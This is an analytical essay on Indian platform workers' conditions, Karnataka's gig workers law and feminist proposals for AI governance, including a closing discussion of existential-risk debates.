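Workers' ratings determine who gets the good hours. A delivery worker in Belagavi said that gold-tier riders can book shifts well ahead, while silver and bronze riders can book only a day before, when the peak hours go in under 15 minutes. An Urban Company worker whose rating had never dropped below 4.8 out of 5 said this had not raised his earnings, although a bad rating always brought punishment. Sapna, in the earlier study, sees her ratings three days late and without the customer's name, so she can't tell what to improve. In Hitesh Potdar's *The App Fixes the Hour*, published by BehanBox, domestic workers say customers marked them down for not smiling after six to eight hours of cleaning.

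Sanjay and colleagues offer little evidence of surveillance beyond one striking story. A food delivery worker had seen a huge screen in a Swiggy office that showed where riders were. He said that when riders gathered, staff broke up the meeting by sending them orders in opposite directions. But software that gives each order to the nearest rider would also scatter a crowd outside a busy restaurant. The evidence that companies punish organisers is better. Ganga, a Zomato rider, told Anousha and Bhargav that the company had deactivated her account and those of 50 others after a strike in 2021.

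Workers were angriest about having nobody to appeal to. One man missed a job because his phone had no signal. He was penalised, and the company said it couldn't help because he had not accepted the booking. Another complained about his work area and then lost access to sofa cleaning, a more skilled job that he considered better than cleaning bathrooms. Managers told him a customer had complained, but he had received no message about it. At the warehouse, workers raise grievances through an app, but they said the personnel department can hide posts that criticise managers. Ganga and her colleagues got their accounts back only after a union arranged a meeting with Zomato at the state's labour department.

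In *Ghost in the Machine*, Hiriyur (2025) found that employees of domestic work platforms, most of them women, phone the workers, create their online profiles, introduce them to households and settle disputes.

### Do apps withhold the last order?

Nancy has to complete 80 orders to earn a bonus. She said that after the 79th, the app sometimes locks her out, reports a technical fault and works again once the bonus period ends. "I feel like they do this on purpose," she said. Zomato riders in Bengaluru similarly told the second research team that the app passes over riders who are close to their target and calls others from several kilometres away.

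Sanjay and colleagues present this as something algorithms do, but neither team checked that suspicion against company data. Two groups in different cities described the same pattern, which is some evidence for it. However, riders are more likely to remember and report missing a bonus by one order than earning it. A fair test would compare riders who are one order short of a target with riders at the same place and time who are far from any target. Only the companies have the records for that, and neither study includes a reply from them.

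Sanjay and colleagues cite a survey by the research group Paigam of 10,000 drivers and delivery workers in eight cities. Over 68% complained of "unexplained and arbitrary deductions through company algorithms". This suggests that distrust is common well beyond the two small samples. But the finding concerns deductions, not withheld orders, and like those samples, it records what workers believe.

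Both teams found participants by referral, and the second also went through union organisers. Only seven of the 31 people in the second study were women, six from the warehouse and one organiser. The second study is useful on algorithmic management but adds little to what the first says about women.

### Why women take the work

Women compare a platform with the other jobs they can get, and those are often bad. For *Risky Business*, Ravi (2025) interviewed ten women who worked or had worked for platforms, mostly as drivers. One had been offered a good job in return for sex, and had worked elsewhere for 15 days without pay. Another said that even ten rupees earned on her own account felt better than an employee's wage, because "we are the owners". The interviews provide evidence of both the appeal and the danger of platform work. Ravi argues that the companies' idea of flexibility suits a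 man who takes risks and has no one to look after, and that it leaves women to handle threats to their safety alone.

Potdar's research on domestic workers is the best corrective to Chami's two studies. Most of the workers Potdar interviewed in Bengaluru spoke well of the apps, mainly because they earned much more. Shanti, a mother of three in Mumbai, makes about 1,000 rupees in a shift of nearly 12 hours. Within months she had paid off her debts, brought her children to the city and put them in school. But she has lost a lot of weight and often needs medicine for her joints before she can sleep. Potdar expects pay and conditions to get worse once investors want profits.

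Platform companies that offer domestic work claim that their workers earn 50% to 100% more than before, and Urban Company promises women "greater access to opportunities, enhanced financial security". Shanti's story supports the claim about money. The companies say less about the costs workers bear, such as the 45,000 rupees Saranya paid for training when she joined. In 2023 Urban Company launched a service for which beauticians had to buy a heavy bed and carry it to each customer. More than 300 women protested at its office, many of them with their beds, and the company ended the service at once.

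### Why transparency is not enough

Sanjay and colleagues share the usual demand that companies explain their algorithms, but think explanations alone would change little. If Amazon painted "1,200 an hour" on the warehouse wall, workers would know the rule but still couldn't change it. *Data Laws at Work*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, reaches the same conclusion about European law. It argues that rights to information and consent suit consumers, who can walk away, whereas workers are under their employer's authority.

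A right that each worker uses alone also doesn't let workers compare how they are treated. Nancy could ask for her own records and learn that her orders stopped at 79, but she would need other riders' records to find out whether theirs did too. IT for Change's *Workers' Data Rights in the Platformized Workplace*, a 2022 paper by Gurumurthy, Chami and two colleagues, therefore proposed collective rights over workers' pooled data, extending the data commons to the workplace. It also proposed that the law treat control by algorithm as a key test of whether someone is an employee. Shadmy (2025), in *Data-Driven Collective Rights*, adds that workers need tools to interpret such data together as well as a right to it.

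The 2025 study's proposals cover software as well as data. Workers and their unions would help design the software, from defining the problem to later revisions. Companies would enter each system in a public register, with its purpose, the data it uses, what it optimises and its known risks. The law would also forbid some uses outright, including deactivating a worker automatically without review by an independent body and "behavioural nudging to overwork". The second ban would be hard to define, because a bonus for the 80th order is such a nudge and many riders want it.

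None of these proposals deals with care duties at home, although auto-acceptance is the study's clearest example of a burden that falls mainly on women. Transparency would not help with auto-acceptance, because everyone already knows the rule. A setting that let a worker enter the time she has to stop would solve much of the problem. Urban Company would probably have heard this suggestion if it had asked beauticians with children.

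Both studies also call for platforms with different owners, but two examples of such platforms have had problems. Kerala's government launched a ride-hailing app, Kerala Savari, in 2022 and took 8% of each fare, compared with the 20% to 30% that private companies take. Drivers found the official fares too low and the app had faults, and the state suspended it in October 2024 for a redesign. Namma Yatri, which Sanjay and colleagues recommend as a model, charges drivers a flat subscription and no commission, but one driver told them that after some cancellations the app offered him fewer rides and gave him no way to explain.

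### What Indian law provides

Indian law has done more to insure workers than to regulate the software that manages them. The central government's Code on Social Security, passed in 2020, covers gig workers, and the government has now notified it (India Briefing, *India's Social Security Code 2020*, 2025). In October 2026 the government set up a national board for gig and platform workers (IANS, *Govt notifies social security boards for gig and unorganised workers*, 2026). The labour minister chairs the board, whose job is to recommend, advise and monitor (Hindustan Times, *Centre notifies social security board for gig, platform and unorganised workers*, 2026). Srivastava (2026), in *UAN Is Not A Safety Net*, objects that giving gig workers an account number in the national provident fund is no substitute for protection. In Telangana, a 2% levy on platforms could raise up to 2.06 billion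 rupees a year for benefits (Reddy, *Telangana Gig Workers Welfare Fund May Mobilise up to Rs 206 Cr*, 2026).

Karnataka's 2025 Act charges platforms a welfare fee of 1% to 5% of each payment to a worker. It is the more interesting law here because it also regulates algorithms, and it partly meets some of the demands in the two studies.

| Demand | What the Act provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
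| Explanation of algorithms | Workers can seek information on the automated systems that affect their pay and conditions | A right for unions to ask |
| Collective data rights | A state welfare board can request aggregated data from platforms | Access for workers' organisations |
| A part in design | Four workers' bodies sit on the board, beside four from the platforms | Any role in designing software |
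| Public register | The board publishes a list of platforms | A list of their algorithms |
| Banned uses | Platforms must act to prevent discrimination by automated systems | Bans on specific practices |
| Appeal | Written reasons and usually 14 days' notice before deactivation, then a company committee and the board | Independent review before deactivation |

Under the Act, a worker can file a grievance over pay, deductions or deactivation, whether a person or an algorithm made the decision, and the board makes the final ruling. Sanjay and colleagues are therefore a little harsh in saying that the Act gives workers no means of challenging an algorithm's decisions, though a worker probably can't use a grievance to challenge the target or formula behind a decision.

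Contracts must also state the worker's right to refuse tasks. Saranya could cite this against compulsory bookings, though the Act doesn't say workers can refuse without penalty. Another section requires adequate rest and access to toilets, which matters to the women who told Potdar they had nowhere to change a sanitary pad. Only one of the board's ten nominated members has to be a woman. The Act doesn't help the warehouse workers in Manesar, which is in Haryana.

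A little-noticed provision might settle the argument about the 79th order. It requires platforms to send every payment to a state verification system. If that system recorded each delivery separately, officials could count how many riders stop one order short of a bonus. Few riders would choose to stop there, so a large number would be suspicious. Until the system is running, however, the state may let companies report their own figures every quarter.

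The Act's weak point is enforcement. The fine for a first offence is at most 5,000 rupees, about a third of a Manesar worker's monthly wage, and the maximum rises to 100,000 for later offences. Siddesh reports in *Swiggy, Zepto, others move Karnataka High Court challenging Gig Workers Welfare Act* that several platforms and their trade association challenged the Act in June 2026, arguing that it conflicts with the central code. In July, according to Siddesh in *Gig Workers Act*, the court refused to suspend the law and ordered the companies to deposit the welfare fee, but temporarily barred coercive action against them. Uber joined the challenge later that month and received the same protection.

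## What rules for AI do Chami and allied feminists propose?

Karnataka's law covers gig workers in one Indian state. For AI as a whole, Chami has worked mostly through collective texts that call for national laws and a treaty. The broadest is *The Declaration of Feminist Digital Justice* (2023), by DAWN and IT for Change. The 36-member working group behind it drew members from Asia and the Pacific, Africa and Latin America, and met between August 2021 and December 2022. Chami's documented role is modest. In its background paper, the Working Group on Feminist Digital Justice (2023) credits her, Gurumurthy and a consultant with editorial guidance and review.

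The Declaration has four parts, on the economy, society, the state and governance, each with a handful of short principles. The first principle on the economy calls for binding law in place of "non-binding AI ethics". A company can drop a voluntary promise of fairness when keeping it becomes expensive, and a woman harmed by the company's software can't sue over the broken promise. The Declaration calls for laws that both remove bias from AI systems and redistribute the AI economy's earnings.

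The Declaration's part on the state calls for safeguards wherever governments use AI or digital identity systems to decide who gets welfare. Suppose a widow's pension stops because software can't match the spelling of her name in two databases. The Declaration holds that nobody should unfairly lose a benefit this way, but it doesn't specify the safeguard. A government could require an official to check each refusal, or keep paying her until she has had a hearing. The second option would protect her better, because an appeal is little use to someone who can't buy food while she waits. According to the background paper, women are among the groups who often lack identity documents, so the same fault would affect them more often.

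The Declaration treats large pools of data as a commons, following the reasoning that Gurumurthy and Chami had applied to health data. It also asks for public development money to build data and AI infrastructure in the poorest countries. Without computers to process the pooled data, a country with a right to use it would have to hand it to a foreign company.

### What Gurumurthy and Chami told BehanBox

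India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. For the BehanBox article *We Need To Remove The Halo Around AI*, Kalia interviewed Gurumurthy and Chami by email before and after the summit. In their joint answers, they complained that India had come to value the speed of AI adoption for its own sake. The government was paying for computing power, opening public datasets to companies and offering tax breaks, while those companies' duties stayed weak.

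They want regulators to examine how companies produce AI, as well as checking products for bias. The *AI value chain* covers every stage of an AI product, from minerals, data centres and data labelling to its sale and use. Suppose a state government buys a chatbot that answers questions about maternity benefits. A bias test might show that it serves Dalit and upper-caste women equally well. The test would not reveal the harm to the women who watched violent videos all day to label them for the model, or to the village that lost water to the data centre. Similarly, Sanjay (2026) argues in *AI Governance*, a set of slides for IT for Change, that more representative data and human oversight can improve a product without reducing its maker's market power.

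Gurumurthy and Chami also want regulators to keep checking a system after its release, and call one-time certification "partial at best and dangerous at worst". Drug regulators similarly collect reports of side effects from approved medicines. The maternity chatbot might pass every test in January and give wrong answers from April, when the rules on benefits change. The interview leaves open who would do the checking, who would pay, and how bad the results would have to be before a regulator could withdraw the product. These details matter because a company that monitors itself has a reason to overlook problems.

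They base their proposals on the Indian constitution, which forbids discrimination and also lets the state take positive steps to make disadvantaged groups equal. They propose a general law to apply these rights to AI, further laws for particular sectors, and new bodies to enforce them. Under an ordinary ban on discrimination, a company that uses software to sort job applications must not let it mark women down. Under the constitutional approach, the company might also have to show that the software selects more women from oppressed castes for job interviews. The interview refers to "affirmative action" but leaves open whether private employers would face quotas, which would be the most disputed part of such a law in India.

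Gurumurthy and Chami also worry about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. As banks and welfare offices come to depend on agents, an attacker who takes over the agents could paralyse the whole service. Gurumurthy and Chami say that India lacks a serious discussion of *red lines* for agents, meaning uses that the law should forbid outright. They don't propose any themselves. One possible red line would be a rule that an agent may recommend stopping a pension but only a named official may stop it.

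The most ambitious proposal is a binding international agreement to govern training data as a commons. AI companies have trained their models on millions of people's books, songs, conversations and websites, and public debate has narrowed to whether copyright law allows this. Copyright works better for individual authors than for communities. If a company trains a music model on recordings of old harvest songs, for example, there may be no living author to sue. A commons could let the singers' community give the recordings to a public university for free, charge a company for them, or refuse to share them. Gurumurthy and Chami want the agreement to cover the ability to build AI as well as the data.

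The harvest songs are an easy case, because one can find the village they come from. Most training data is text from all over the internet, and no community can speak for a billion web pages. The proposal also doesn't cover models that companies have already trained. Gurumurthy and Chami call how the world would reach such an agreement "the million-dollar question", and admit they don't know the answer.

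### From red lines to baselines

On 18 February 2026, during the summit, IT for Change and its partners held a round table for more than 40 researchers, campaigners and policy specialists. Chami helped design it and led the group on AI markets. Shobhit S. and Sanjay (2026) turned the discussions into an issue brief, *AI Governance from the South*, which covers some of what the interview leaves out. The brief sets "baselines", conditions that every AI system must meet, and treats a company's breach of any baseline as crossing a red line. The table gives one baseline and one red line from each of the brief's four subjects.

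| Subject | Baseline | Red line |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Lead companies share legal liability with their subcontractors | No release of a system without verifiable disclosure of working conditions |
| Environment | Assessment of effects from mining to daily use | No data centre without the prior consent of affected communities |
| Markets | Competition rules that apply before a company abuses its position | No exclusive control of data or computing power that shuts out newcomers |
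| Democracy | Independent audits of algorithms that shape public debate | No mass surveillance, including facial recognition and predictive policing |

Governments usually draw red lines around uses of AI, such as building weapons of mass destruction. Shobhit S. and Sanjay also draw them around how a company makes an AI system. A regulator could therefore ban a harmless translation app because its maker would not disclose the working conditions of the people who labelled its data.

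Meta faced lawsuits and bad publicity over the treatment of content moderators in Kenya, so it moved the work to Ghana, where, according to the brief, conditions were much the same. Kenyan labour law doesn't protect workers in Ghana. A rule that applies where the product is sold would cover moderators in both countries, provided the market was too large for the company to abandon.

Hardly any system would pass today. The brief criticizes companies for not publishing the energy and water use of particular AI systems, yet it would forbid systems that lack such figures. Read literally, that rules out nearly every large model and any small tool built on one. A women's cooperative that adapts a free model to its own dialect cannot find out who labelled the original data, while a large company could at least pay auditors to trace its suppliers. The brief sets no transition period and makes no exception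 for small developers, although they are the people it is most meant to help.

Some of the red lines are aims rather than specific limits. The brief would prohibit "market structures that entrench concentration", but it sets no market share or other threshold at which a regulator would act. Its argument about gender needs more evidence. The brief says that data centres compete with households for water, that women then spend longer fetching it, and that girls leave school to help. This is a plausible case of social reproduction absorbing a company's costs. The brief cites a study of data centres and water conflicts in Santiago, Chile, but gives no figures for the hours women spend fetching water or for girls' schooling.

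### The ReGenAI statement and the FemFirst Lab

The brief is part of a wider campaign. In October and November 2025, more than 60 people met in Bengaluru for a conference that Chami designed with Gurumurthy, Shobhit S. and Sanjay. The conference produced IT for Change's *ReGen AI*, a one-page statement that calls for a "New Deal for the AI Economy". Its four headings are dignified work, diversified economies, plural knowledge and "planetary flourishing". Chami is one of several dozen co-creators, and CIPESA (2026), an African internet policy group, has endorsed the statement.

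The statement is too short to explain how any of this would happen. *Towards Regenerative AI*, the conference report by Shobhit S., Nayyar and Vaidya, lists possible methods. Companies would have to prove that a system is safe and benefits the public before releasing it. Governments would tax AI profits and pay for shared computing power, and public laboratories might cooperate on basic AI research as physicists do at CERN. Officials would also ask whether they need AI at all. For example, the law already states who qualifies for a benefit, so software that predicts eligibility may add cost and confusion.

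IT for Change is also funding alternatives, with money from Canada's International Development Research Centre. Its April 2026 call for applications, *A Feminist AI Incubator*, offered teams in South and Southeast Asia 10,000 to 35,000 Canadian dollars and a year of mentoring to build a working prototype at its FemFirst Lab. Each team must have a woman or a transgender or non-binary person as a co-leader, use open-source technology, and develop its tool with the community the tool serves. The call doesn't mention Chami.

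The lab defines feminist AI by "Context, Care, and Co-implication", which in practice means paying attention to who holds power where a tool will be used, to mutual care among the people it affects, and to its environmental costs. One suggested project is a "feminist work management system" for labour platforms, which could let a beautician set a time to stop taking bookings. Another is transport technology for women's safety, though it could easily end up recording women's movements. Grants of this size are enough to adapt an existing model but far too small to train a large one, so some teams will probably depend on models from the companies the campaign criticises.

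### What governments adopted

The feminists' main attempt to influence a global agreement came before ChatGPT made AI a subject for summits. In 2022, IT for Change and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, consulted almost 100 academics, activists and trade unionists from the Global South. Gurumurthy and Chami turned the results into the *Charter of Feminist Demands from the Global South*, a submission to the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024.

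| The charter's demand | What the Compact contains |
|---|---|
| A binding global framework | A political commitment |
| A data commons, with prior claims for the communities that data comes from | A working group that may consider how to share the benefits of data |
| An independent UN body, in place of policymaking shared with companies | A scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI |
| A digital development tax | A call for public and private contributions to an AI fund |
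| No militarisation of AI | Commitments outside the military domain only |

The table is perhaps slightly more favourable to the Compact than the people who wrote the charter would be. The panel's annual report must be "non-prescriptive", according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. Euronews (2024) describes a fund that would rely on contributions from governments and companies, whereas revenue from a tax would not depend on their willingness to give. The charter also aimed for the poorer half of the population to receive half of the digital economy's value by 2030, a target the Compact's working group is unlikely to approach.

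The working group on data is the closest thing to a success. It has 27 member states and 27 other members, including eight from business and eight from civil society, according to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*. Gurumurthy is a member, although the charter had rejected this kind of mixed body as captured by corporations. Joining was probably sensible, because Brazil and a business representative led the group's discussions on sharing the benefits of data, and refusing to attend would have left fewer people to argue for the communities. The group was preparing its report to the UN General Assembly when it met in September 2026.

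Other decisions went against the charter. In December 2025 the General Assembly completed its 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS+20). It made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, where companies, governments and campaigners meet as participants in the same debate. *Our Advocacy Statements* records that IT for Change and its allies had warned during the negotiations against an overly optimistic account of progress.

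In its AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025, the Indian government decided against a separate AI law for now. The guidelines rely on existing statutes and voluntary measures, and one of their principles is "innovation over restraint", nearly the opposite of the ReGenAI statement's explicit call for restraint. They also propose a national database of AI incidents, which would partly provide the continuous checks that Gurumurthy and Chami want if companies had to report to it. India's binding rules on AI-made images show that the government will legislate when it sees a specific harm.

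### Growth, surveillance and the missing treaty

Strict rules may do the most harm in the countries that these feminists want to help. A start-up in Dhaka can't afford the lawyers that Google can, and a two-year delay to a health tool harms the patients who need it in the meantime. Shobhit S. and colleagues reply that red lines can steer innovation towards useful work without reducing it. Gurumurthy and Chami add that the spread of a technology isn't a benefit in itself, and point to the harm social media has done to young people.

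The reply works for narrow bans, since a country that forbids predictive policing loses little growth and its programmers can build something else. It works less well for duties that fall on every system, such as tracing all the labour behind a model. The brief's environmental section offers a partial answer. It would match the approval process to a system's use of energy, water and land, which would make approval easier for small tools. The same idea could apply to the labour rules.

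Public AI infrastructure carries as much danger of state surveillance as a public pool of menstrual data. A participant in the charter's consultations said that Asian governments had regulated Big Tech to extend their own control of the economy. Gurumurthy and Chami took the warning seriously, and their charter calls for remedies against states as well as companies that seize digital resources. The later brief would ban facial recognition for mass surveillance. But in the interview they say that India has "partly got right" the link between AI and its digital public infrastructure, the state-backed systems for identity, payments and data sharing. A ban on surveillance needs an enforcer whom the government can't dismiss, and neither the charter nor the brief explains how to create one.

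The treaty has the worst prospects. When South Africa led the G20, it proposed including labour and mineral extraction in AI governance, but rich countries had the proposal weakened. In the UN working group, the United States opposed universal principles on data, arguing that each state should govern data for itself. Southern campaigners also appeal to sovereignty, but against American companies, so the principle alone doesn't determine which rules to adopt. India is also unlikely to champion the treaty. Gurumurthy and Chami say its position in trade talks with Britain was close to what the large technology companies want.

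Public purchasing, which the conference report recommends, offers a quicker route. Without a treaty, a state government that buys a maternity chatbot can use the contract to require disclosure of working conditions, regular checks and a right of appeal. Purchasing would test whether suppliers can meet the baselines at a reasonable price, though it can't create a global commons of training data.

### The dispute over existential risk

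In the interview, Gurumurthy and Chami urge campaigners to reject "long-termism", which they define as "the inevitability of AI's existential risks to humanity becoming a reality". Few longtermists would accept this definition. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is among the most important moral tasks, because so many people may live in it. A longtermist may worry more about pandemics than about AI, and someone can fear extinction by AI for the sake of people alive now.

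Most people who fear an existential catastrophe from AI don't think it is inevitable. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance at about one in ten over the next century, and he wrote the book to argue for lowering it. In 2026, researchers who warn of extinction still speak of probabilities. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think people can prevent the disaster by not building superintelligent AI.

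Shobhit S. and Sanjay make a better version of the criticism in the brief, objecting that "AI safety" confines governance to technical and often speculative risks and neglects present inequality. Attention is limited, and a minister who spends a summit on superintelligence may have no time for data labellers. Still, the brief offers no evidence that concern about these risks has displaced concern about inequality, and the remedies overlap. Both camps would welcome a rule that companies must prove a system safe before release. They would also welcome red lines for agents, since safety researchers study risks such as an attack that paralyses a country's banks.

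Gurumurthy and Chami differ more deeply over ownership from people who fear losing control of a very capable AI. Those people would be just as afraid of an AI that belonged to a cooperative. Gurumurthy and Chami think an AI that obeyed its owners perfectly could still do great harm, because the owners would be a few companies. Both fears may be justified. The interview also lists "the rights of future generations" among the principles that should guide AI law, and a longtermist would agree.
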